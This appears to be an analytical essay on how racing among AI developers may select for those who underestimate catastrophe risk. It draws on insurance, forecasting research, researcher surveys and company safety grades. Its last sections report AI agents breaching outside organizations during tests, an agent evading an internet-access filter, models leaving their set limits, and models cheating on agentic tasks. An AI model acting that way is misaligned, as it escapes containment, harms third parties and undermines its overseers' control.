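In insurance, the winner's curse comes from underestimating harm, as it would among AI developers. A customer who asks several insurers for a price will usually choose the lowest, which tends to come from the company that expects the fewest claims. Suppose a policy will cost $100 in claims on average, and five insurers estimate this cost with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $10. If each adds 10% to its estimate, the lowest price averages about $97, and the winner loses nearly $3 per policy. Insurers would have to add about 13% to break even on the policies they win.

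Liability insurance covers damages that a customer may have to pay to others. Claims can arrive years after the insurer sells the policy, so the insurer may not learn for a long time whether it charged enough. American liability cover was cheap in the early 1980s, and then prices jumped and some customers couldn't get cover at all. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) examined whether some insurers had charged too little.

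An insurer might sell liability cover too cheaply for either of two reasons. It might underestimate future claims, as in the winner's curse. Or it might be gambling, because its owners can lose only what they have invested, and state guaranty funds pay many of the claims if it fails. In both cases the insurer should grow fast and later have to raise its forecast of claims. Faster-growing insurers did tend to revise their forecasts upward more, but that fits both motives, and some of the results point to gambling. Cheap liability cover is therefore only weak evidence that insurers who underestimated claims had taken over the market, just as speed is only weak evidence that an AI developer underestimates catastrophe risk.

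Harrington and Danzon also explain how a few cheap insurers could lower prices across the industry. A careful insurer that has spent years building its customer base may match a price it thinks is too low, because losing those customers would cost it more. This resembles the extension of Polborn's model in which worried developers keep pace with the most optimistic one.

Liability claims arrive eventually, but an insurer that covers rare disasters can charge too little for decades and still look well run. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers around $15 billion in 1992 and bankrupted several of them. Southern Florida had gone many years without comparable damage, so premiums based on recent claims had seemed sufficient. The surviving companies raised prices and relied much more on computer models of storms. They could do this because the disaster left most of the industry and its customers in place.

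An uneventful record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If a developer thinks the risk of catastrophe from each major release is equally likely to be 3.4% or 10%, one uneventful release should lower the probability it gives to the 10% figure only from 50% to 48%. Ten should lower it to 33%. If the true risk is 10%, the developer still has a 35% chance of getting through ten releases safely, and it will then have moved towards the wrong answer by sound reasoning. Smaller accidents could provide more evidence, but only if their causes resemble those of a catastrophe.

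### Forecasters and star performers

Forecasters receive feedback much sooner, because anyone can compare a prediction with what happened. But the public may remember only the successes.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose that one new product in a hundred becomes a huge hit, and nobody can reliably tell which. A careful forecaster never predicts a hit and makes one error per hundred products. A reckless one who picks twenty of them at random makes about 21 errors but occasionally names the winner, so the only forecasters who correctly predict a hit are reckless ones.

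Denrell and Fang found, in two laboratory experiments and in economists' predictions for the *Wall Street Journal* from 2002 to 2005, that people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. This is one person in a small group, but the mechanism is general. Good forecasters who know their evidence is weak predict something close to the usual outcome, so they seldom make the extreme predictions that bring fame.

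In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012), Denrell and Liu argue that although results usually improve with ability, luck or early success can matter so much at the very top that the best performers are less able, on average, than those just below them. Suppose half of all investors are skilled and cautious, with returns that average 10% and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The other half are less skilled and gamble, with returns that average 5% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. About 62% of the investors who earn between 15% and 20% are then skilled, while nearly all of those who earn more than 30% are gamblers.

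The effect depends on some people taking much larger gambles than others, or on early success making later success easier. Both are plausible in AI, where a developer can stake billions on one approach and use the resulting revenue to pay for the next system. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the leader's result may not be extreme enough to reverse the usual link between performance and ability.

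Neither study measures beliefs about danger. A developer may have bet heavily on AI progress because it expected extremely powerful systems, and that expectation could also raise its estimate of catastrophe risk. If it is right about progress, it can gain investors and a reputation for good judgment, but its estimate of the risk remains untested. Checking all its forecasts could show whether it had also made many bad predictions about progress. Until a catastrophe happens, the same check does little to show whether a developer that puts the risk at 3% is more accurate than one that puts it at 10%.

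## Surveys: how far estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ

Nobody can yet check which estimates of catastrophe risk are accurate, but surveys can show how much they differ. The spread matters because the leader's underestimate grows in proportion to s, the standard deviation of developers' errors. The earlier examples mostly assumed that s was 1 in log-odds.

### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and about 15% (2,778 people) took part.

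Each respondent got one of three similar questions at random. The most general was about the chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
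| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers to the general question. The middle 90% of those answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The last row of the table is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe in general, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues mention a related study with a much larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.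 The graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing example odds of unlikely events.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, with 1,489 respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. Because many people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% straight to 10%.

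Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Another suspicion is that worried people are more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started reached the end, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%.

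If people who put the risk below 5% were only half as likely to respond as everyone else, and answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, the median estimate among all the invited researchers would be about 2.4% instead of 5%. But the selection effect depends on the spread of estimates, which would narrow by only about a tenth.

### Forecasters and company staff

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its forecasting tournament on existential risks. Kauk notes that the subject specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were roughly ten times those of the superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). Participants had a financial incentive to write persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. This suggests that the two groups disagreed not only because they had different information.

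The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about less extreme harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The superforecasters had worried less about extinction but were slightly more worried about this much smaller disaster, so a forecaster's view of one kind of harm is a poor guide to their view of the other.

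Staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented in the 2024 researcher survey, because their companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. But several gave their own estimates in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. The figures below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and a Czech article about interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research.

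| Person | Employer | Chance of human extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

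These numbers aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and one is conditional. If we spread the risk evenly over time, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1% a year and Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year, so Williams's figure is about thirty times Hubinger's, not seven times. But Williams's figure applies only if a condition is met. Someone who agreed with him and gave that condition a one-in-seven chance would put the risk from that scenario at 10%.

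News reports can also misstate the period an estimate covers. The body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which leaves only three or four years.

Public statements may also differ from what people believe. Coxon wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, the heads of AI companies are less optimistic than they appear in public, and a comparison based on their public statements would exaggerate the selection effect. But this is one former employee's account, and a company can also gain from talk of danger, which makes its product sound powerful. Mary Phuong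 of Google DeepMind told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

### The spread in log-odds

We estimate the standard deviation in log-odds from the quartiles of the survey answers, because we can't calculate it directly when some answers are 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity. The lower and upper quartiles of a bell curve are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so we divide the distance between them in log-odds by 1.35.

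For the general question in 2023, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points. Grace and colleagues' table gives only this width, but the range was most likely 1% to 20%, since people favor round numbers. In log-odds, those endpoints are −4.60 and −1.39, a difference of 3.21, so the standard deviation is about 2.4. The upper end of Kauk's range implies that 5% of answers were above 70%. This fits a bell curve in log-odds with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.3, which is nearly the same as the first estimate.

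The 2024 results suggest a smaller spread. The median was 10% and the upper quartile about 25%, which implies a standard deviation of 1.6 in log-odds, though this uses only the upper half of the answers.

Suppose five developers' risk estimates differ as much as the researchers' did in 2023, all of this difference is error, and the most optimistic developer leads. The leader's estimate is then 2.8 log-odds too low on average. For a true risk of 10%, an error of that size gives an estimate of 0.7%, compared with 3.4% in the earlier example. With the 2024 spread, the estimate is 1.6%. If optimism has only a modest influence on who leads (r = 0.3), the estimates are 4.6% with the 2023 spread and 5.9% with the 2024 spread.

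The people in the survey don't run AI companies. The few people who do may disagree less than a thousand researchers would, because they follow the same evidence closely and often know each other. Or they may disagree more, because they have fortunes at stake. We don't know which, so the 2.4 figure is at best a rough guide to how much they disagree.

A small spread between estimates would not prove that their errors are small. Kauk put the general question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log-odds. The models were probably trained on much the same material. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk doesn't regard their answers as independent judgments. If developers relied on such models to estimate the risk, they would disagree less but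 share more of their errors.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. If so, the errors are large, which allows a stronger selection effect. But a developer might also consider such numbers meaningless and ignore them when deciding how fast to go. The selection effect would then be weak, because low estimates would have little influence on a developer's pace.

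### When disagreement isn't error

Some of the disagreement in the surveys comes from how people interpret the questions, not from how dangerous they think AI is. Two people may both expect a future in which AI systems run the economy and people live comfortably, but give different answers because only one of them counts that as "severe disempowerment".

How much this reduces the leader's underestimate depends on whether differences other than error also affect the race. If people only interpret the question differently, their answers change but their building speed doesn't, so the race still selects for error alone. If they hold different values, the race selects for those too. A developer that wouldn't mind handing control to AI has less reason to wait, and may lead for that reason rather than because it misjudged the risk.

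The table shows both cases for five developers, using the 2023 spread, a true risk of 10% and a race that the most optimistic developer always wins. The first column is the share of the variance in the answers due to error.

| Share that is error | Leader's estimate if the rest is only wording | Leader's estimate if the rest also speeds developers up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half | 1.5% | 2.7% |
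| A quarter | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| A tenth | 4.4% | 7.8% |

Even if only a quarter of the variance is error, the leader's estimate is about a quarter to half of the true risk. If r is also 0.3, it would be at least 7%.

Differences in priors, the assumptions people start from before they look at the evidence, are harder to classify. Someone who starts from how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes will estimate a much lower risk than someone who starts from what happened to other species when humans appeared. Both may reason well, but if the developers face one shared risk, at most one of the two estimates is right. Differences in priors therefore count as error when we calculate how much the leader underestimates the risk.

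### Selection among those who warn

Selection also affects who becomes known for warning about AI. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible rarely campaigns against it, and journalists have little reason to quote someone who puts it at 2%. In the earlier example, with a true risk of 10% and errors of 1 in log-odds, the highest of five estimates averages 26%, and the highest of fifty averages 51%. There are only a few frontier developers but many people who could become known for a warning, so the most prominent warnings may be further from the truth than the leading developer's estimate.

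*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how strong this selection can be. It reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers on nearly the same question in the 2023 survey. The gap between 5% and 50%, the midpoint of that range, is 2.9 log-odds, about as large as the leader's underestimate with the 2023 spread. Self-selection probably doesn't account for all of it, because the question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

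Palisade Research acknowledges the same problem with its interviews. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. At the time of SMARTmania's article, Palisade had released 12 of its 22 filmed interviews.

Knowledge might explain some of the difference between those who warn and those who don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning more may make people worry more, but people who are already worried are also the most likely to study the subject. Grace and colleagues raise this same problem with their own survey, in which researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those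 who had thought little about it gave 5%.

### Whether AI tops the list of threats by mistake

In June 2026, a blogger applied the optimizer's curse to lists of threats to humanity, which often have AI at or near the top. If the estimates contain large errors, the top threat will often rank first because somebody overestimated it.

The blogger tested this with a simulation in which an evaluator estimates the risk from 100 threats, each with at least a one in ten million chance of wiping out humanity. More dangerous threats are rarer. One in ten is ten times as dangerous as the minimum, and one in a hundred is a hundred times as dangerous. The evaluator's estimates are unbiased on a logarithmic scale, but about a third are wrong by more than a factor of 100. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the threat rated most dangerous was more than 50,000-fold. In one run, the evaluator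 put that threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%.

On this view, people who estimate only the risk from AI also face the problem, because they would not be considering AI if others had not ranked it highly, and they may share those people's mistakes.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the assumed spread of errors. By the blogger's rule of thumb, it grows about a hundredfold each time the standard deviation of the errors rises by one order of magnitude. The simulation used a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The spread in the 2023 survey corresponds to about one, which would still produce an overestimate of around 500-fold.

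One commenter replied that the choice of numbers fully explains the result, since nearly all the true risks lie within a factor of 100 of each other while the estimates vary by a factor of 100 million. The blogger reran the simulation with smaller errors and more variation between threats, and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold. Another commenter objected that the model excludes truly dangerous threats from the start. The formula confirms this, since it gives about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. A reported risk of 10% is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever the evidence for it, so we can't use the simulation to determine whether AI is a truly dangerous threat.

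The same commenter argued that several people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had ranked or quantified the threats, and that evidence has since accumulated. The blogger argues that a small, closely connected community overestimated the risk early on and passed that estimate on. It is hard to tell from the numbers which account is right, because 10% is now such a familiar answer. Hubinger, Nanda and most of Kauk's language models gave estimates close to it. So did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

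If the blogger is even partly right, the leading developer's optimism could cancel out an overestimate that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 0.7%, but a shared mistake has raised the typical estimate to 10%. With the 2023 spread of estimates, the most optimistic of five developers would put the risk at 0.7% on average, which is correct. The selection would be as strong as before, but it would put the most accurate developer in the lead.

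### Who goes into AI research

According to an older argument, surveys of AI researchers understate the danger because people who expect AI to end badly may choose another career, just as people who think a business will fail don't start it. This would be an earlier round of the same selection, before any race between companies begins.

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, but that expectation can make them more worried about catastrophe. The selection argument concerns only optimism about safety. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers in industry and in universities had the same median estimate of 5%, so there is no sign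 that people who worry about the risk avoid companies in general. They could still avoid the frontier developers, which the surveys cover poorly.

Researchers' opinions also don't determine how fast companies develop AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Those researchers could persuade governments or refuse to work on the systems, but a single developer that disagrees can continue.

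## AI companies: whether the leaders are those who fear catastrophe least

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each had founders or heads who publicly called advanced AI a grave threat, and one of OpenAI's did so before the company existed. This contradicts the simplest form of the selection argument, which implies that the companies now in front were founded or led by people who saw little danger in the technology.

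### What the founders said

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects many of these statements. Shortly before Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said that unless people program the first AGIs correctly, natural selection will favor systems that put their own survival first. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Even his lower figure is twice AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in the 2023 survey.

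If these people meant what they said, the correlation r between optimism and the lead could be close to zero or even negative. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that all of them did. They suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. They also see no horror in Altman's remark that year that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They are guessing at what other people believe, and people do joke about things they fear. Still, a warning that attracts money is weaker evidence of belief than one that goes against the speaker's interests.

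A company's owners may also not share its founder's worry. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account of a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". If the account is accurate, the two may have agreed about how likely this was but disagreed about whether it would be a loss.

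Whether the founders count as worried also depends on whom we compare them with. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in 2015 already thought making a superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. They think the leaders of the top companies had nearly all heard the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal, but convinced themselves that building it would be fine. So the race may have selected the optimists from a small, unusually worried group.

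A calculation shows how this could look from outside. Suppose ten people take superintelligence seriously enough to consider starting a company. Their risk estimates center on 30%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and the most optimistic of the ten goes ahead. On average, that founder will put the risk at about 8%. To most of the public this would sound alarming, although nine better-informed people thought the danger was greater. (Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the true risk is far higher than any of these numbers, so to them almost any founder would look like an optimist.)

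This selection can continue after a company is founded. People who become more worried than their colleagues may leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, or the company may dismiss them. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and he thought the company had given no good explanation. If the most worried employees are the most likely to go, for whatever reason, a company's judgment can drift away from what its founders wrote.

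### Capability and safety grades

We measure developers' capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. We measure caution with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows the six companies that have both measures.

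| Company | Best model's score | Overall safety grade | Grade for existential safety | Published safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Detailed framework, with a commitment to outside audits |
| OpenAI | 62 | C (2.28) | D+ | Framework, but company leaders can overrule its safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | 60 | C (2.01) | D | Framework that covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use; unclear who can stop a release |
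| Meta | 36–50 | D+ (1.32) | F | Framework, but no system for auditing it |
| Z.ai | 32 | D− (0.88) | F | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) | F | No framework |

The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and those for OpenAI and Google follow from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Meta has a range because its cheap Muse Ember scores 36, while its stronger Muse Wonder ranked no higher in October than a Google model that scored 50. The safety grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they leave out that summer's incidents. The institute also gave Alibaba Cloud a D− and failed xAI and Mistral.

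The two rankings are identical except that Z.ai and DeepSeek tie on capability. Their rank correlation is 0.99, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With six companies, the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. It would still be significant after two separate swaps between neighbors in the ranking, but a third would lower it to 0.83, which is not significant.

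The result therefore passes, and the more capable companies get the better grades, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the simple selection argument. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number alone.

The test treats the six companies as independent cases, although they fall into groups. The top three are rich American developers with published safety frameworks, and the bottom two are Chinese companies without them. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership on safety. Many of the indicators also depend on things that cost money, such as outside testing, trials with human subjects and detailed documentation, so richer companies can get good grades more easily.

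The ranking also depends on the capability measure. Arena is a site where users vote between anonymous models. Google ranked first there in the last full week of November, followed by Meta and Anthropic, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Meta and Anthropic were within the margin of error, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. For the four American companies in the table, the correlation between capability and safety grade is 1 with the Intelligence Index and −0.6 with Arena. Neither is significant, since two rankings of four companies have an 8% chance of being in exactly the same or exactly the reverse order by luck.

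A company's safety ranking also depends on which fault testers look for and which of its models they test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of how models behave as agents, which the startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

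Most importantly, none of these measures shows what a company's leaders believe about catastrophe risk. A careful company might estimate the risk as low because it trusts its own precautions, and a careless one might go ahead despite thinking the risk is high. The reviewers also found that public reassurances from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct, so those leaders' statements are a poor guide to their beliefs too.

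Even with better measures, there would be too few companies to test the relationship reliably. If the true correlation between optimism and being in the lead were 0.3, a sample of six companies would give a statistically significant result less than one time in ten. We would need about 85 frontier developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Why worried people might lead

At least three explanations could account for leaders who talk about catastrophe. They have different implications for the selection argument.

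One is that expecting AI to be powerful makes people both invest in it and fear it. Take three invented developers whose estimates depend on two judgments:

| Developer | Chance that AI becomes extremely powerful soon | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 90% | 35% | 32% |

A sees no great prize and invests little. C sees the prize but considers it too dangerous to pursue. B invests heavily and takes the lead. In a survey that asked only about overall risk, B would look more worried than A. But if extremely powerful AI really has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average of the three estimates, then B is the most mistaken about the danger that matters. The race has selected for optimism about that danger, and the survey would not reveal it.

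This can happen with many developers too. Suppose that investment rises with how powerful a developer expects AI to be and falls equally strongly with how dangerous the developer expects powerful AI to be, both on a logarithmic scale. If the two judgments vary equally and independently, overall risk estimates are uncorrelated with investment. Yet if the true danger is 10%, the leader of five developers will, on average, estimate it at below 5%. If opinions about AI's power vary twice as much as opinions about its danger, developers that invest more will tend to have higher overall risk estimates (a correlation of 0.6), but the leader will still estimate the danger at only about 6%.

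The public record fits this explanation fairly well. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Amodei, whose estimate of the risk is high, has also compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leadership plays down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismisses them. Mistral isn't among the leading companies, but a single company proves little, and Mistral may lag for other reasons.

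Another possibility is that selection acts on what developers think will happen if they build the system themselves. A founder can believe that AI is extremely dangerous if others build it but acceptable if he does, as with the saviour premium in the race models.

Several times, people worried about how others would develop AI appear to have added another developer to the race. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever later left to found Safe Superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the heads of AI companies tend to be wrongly convinced that some high-level idea would make the safety problem easy. If they are right, the leading developer underestimates the risk of its own method, and asking general questions about the dangers of AI would not reveal this.

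Musk gave a different reason for founding xAI. He had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet for fear of making *The Terminator* real. He then concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but added that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. This reasoning would hold even if xAI were no safer than its rivals. Someone who thinks he can't change the odds of catastrophe has no reason to slow down because of them, so his risk estimate has little effect on his pace.

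The remaining explanation is that money, computing power and talent decide who leads, and beliefs about risk hardly matter. How quickly the lead changes supports this. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 60, Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, and by 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had passed Fable. It is unlikely that any company's view of catastrophe changed enough in three weeks to explain this. The order among the top three seems to depend mostly on who released a model last. If selection for optimism occurs, it probably affects which companies belong to the leading group.

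Resources help a company get into the leading group. Zvi reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *AI #195* mentions that the company first sold shares to the public in mid-November. But a successful model also brings in revenue, so money is partly a result of leading. The role of money also doesn't rule out selection for optimism, because if investors prefer confident founders, those with low risk estimates will have more to spend.

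To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask company leaders more precise questions, preferably in confidence. They would also need answers from people who considered founding or joining a frontier developer but decided against it. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| Evidence | If belief in AI's power drives both investment and fear | If confidence in one's own safety work decides | If resources decide |
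|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' overall risk estimates | Often higher than other people's | Could be high or low | About the same as those of less successful rivals |
| Their estimates of the danger if AI becomes extremely powerful | Lower than those of others who expect such AI | High for rivals' systems, low for their own | About the same as those of less successful rivals |
| Gap between their estimates for their own system and for a rival's | No larger than at other companies | Largest at the leading companies | No larger than at other companies |
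| What happens when a worried developer suddenly gets more money | It holds back much of the money | It speeds up if it trusts its own methods | It moves up the ranking |

The question about rivals would be the most revealing. If OpenAI's leaders put the risk from their own system at 5% and from Anthropic's at 15%, and Anthropic's leaders said the reverse, researchers could tell that at least one group was wrong without knowing the true risk. Early answers would be more useful than late ones, because running a company can change what someone believes about it. The closest available substitute is what founders said before their companies existed, but their audiences included possible investors and employees.

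### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its systems became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

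Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced systems. This argument describes a selection effect in which careful developers withdraw and leave careless ones in the lead.

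The winner's curse suggests a different result when the developer that withdraws is the leader. In the earlier example with estimates of 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, the developer at 4% leads. If it stops, the developer at 7%, whose estimate is more accurate, takes the lead. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the runner-up is less careful than the company it replaces.

The safety grades partly support Anthropic's argument. If Anthropic had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI would have led the Intelligence Index, with a safety grade of C compared with Anthropic's C+. But that is a small drop, and the companies without any safety framework were about thirty points behind on the index. If one developer paused, the lead would pass to the next company in line, not to the least careful one. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a long pause, or for one that several careful companies joined while the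 others did not.

Even the least careful developer can make this argument if it believes its rivals are worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 15% chance. Staying in the race seems to reduce the risk by ten percentage points. If staying also makes everyone hurry, which adds three points whoever wins, the developer still sees a net reduction of seven points. But if the true figures are 10% and 12%, staying increases the risk by one point.

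The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, complained that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

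At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three attached conditions. According to the institute, several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't specify what would start or end a pause.

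A developer that follows such a policy sets its pace according to its rivals', as in the extended version of Polborn's model. It can sincerely call for a slowdown and still move as fast as a rival that sees no danger, so observers can infer little about its beliefs from its conduct.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite the weaker pledges, both leading companies stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, and neither waited for the other to agree.

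In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

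OpenAI announced another pause in September after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company said it would halt all other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

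The training pauses followed incidents, which suggests that the companies had underestimated this danger. For example, two developers might be unsure whether their containment is sound. An agent has a 2% chance of escaping within six months if the containment is sound and a 50% chance if it is weak. One developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the containment is weak, and the other thinks 60%. After a single escape, the first should raise its estimate to 57% and the second to 97%. The first developer would be surprised and have good reason to stop work, while the second should have strengthened its containment before the escape.

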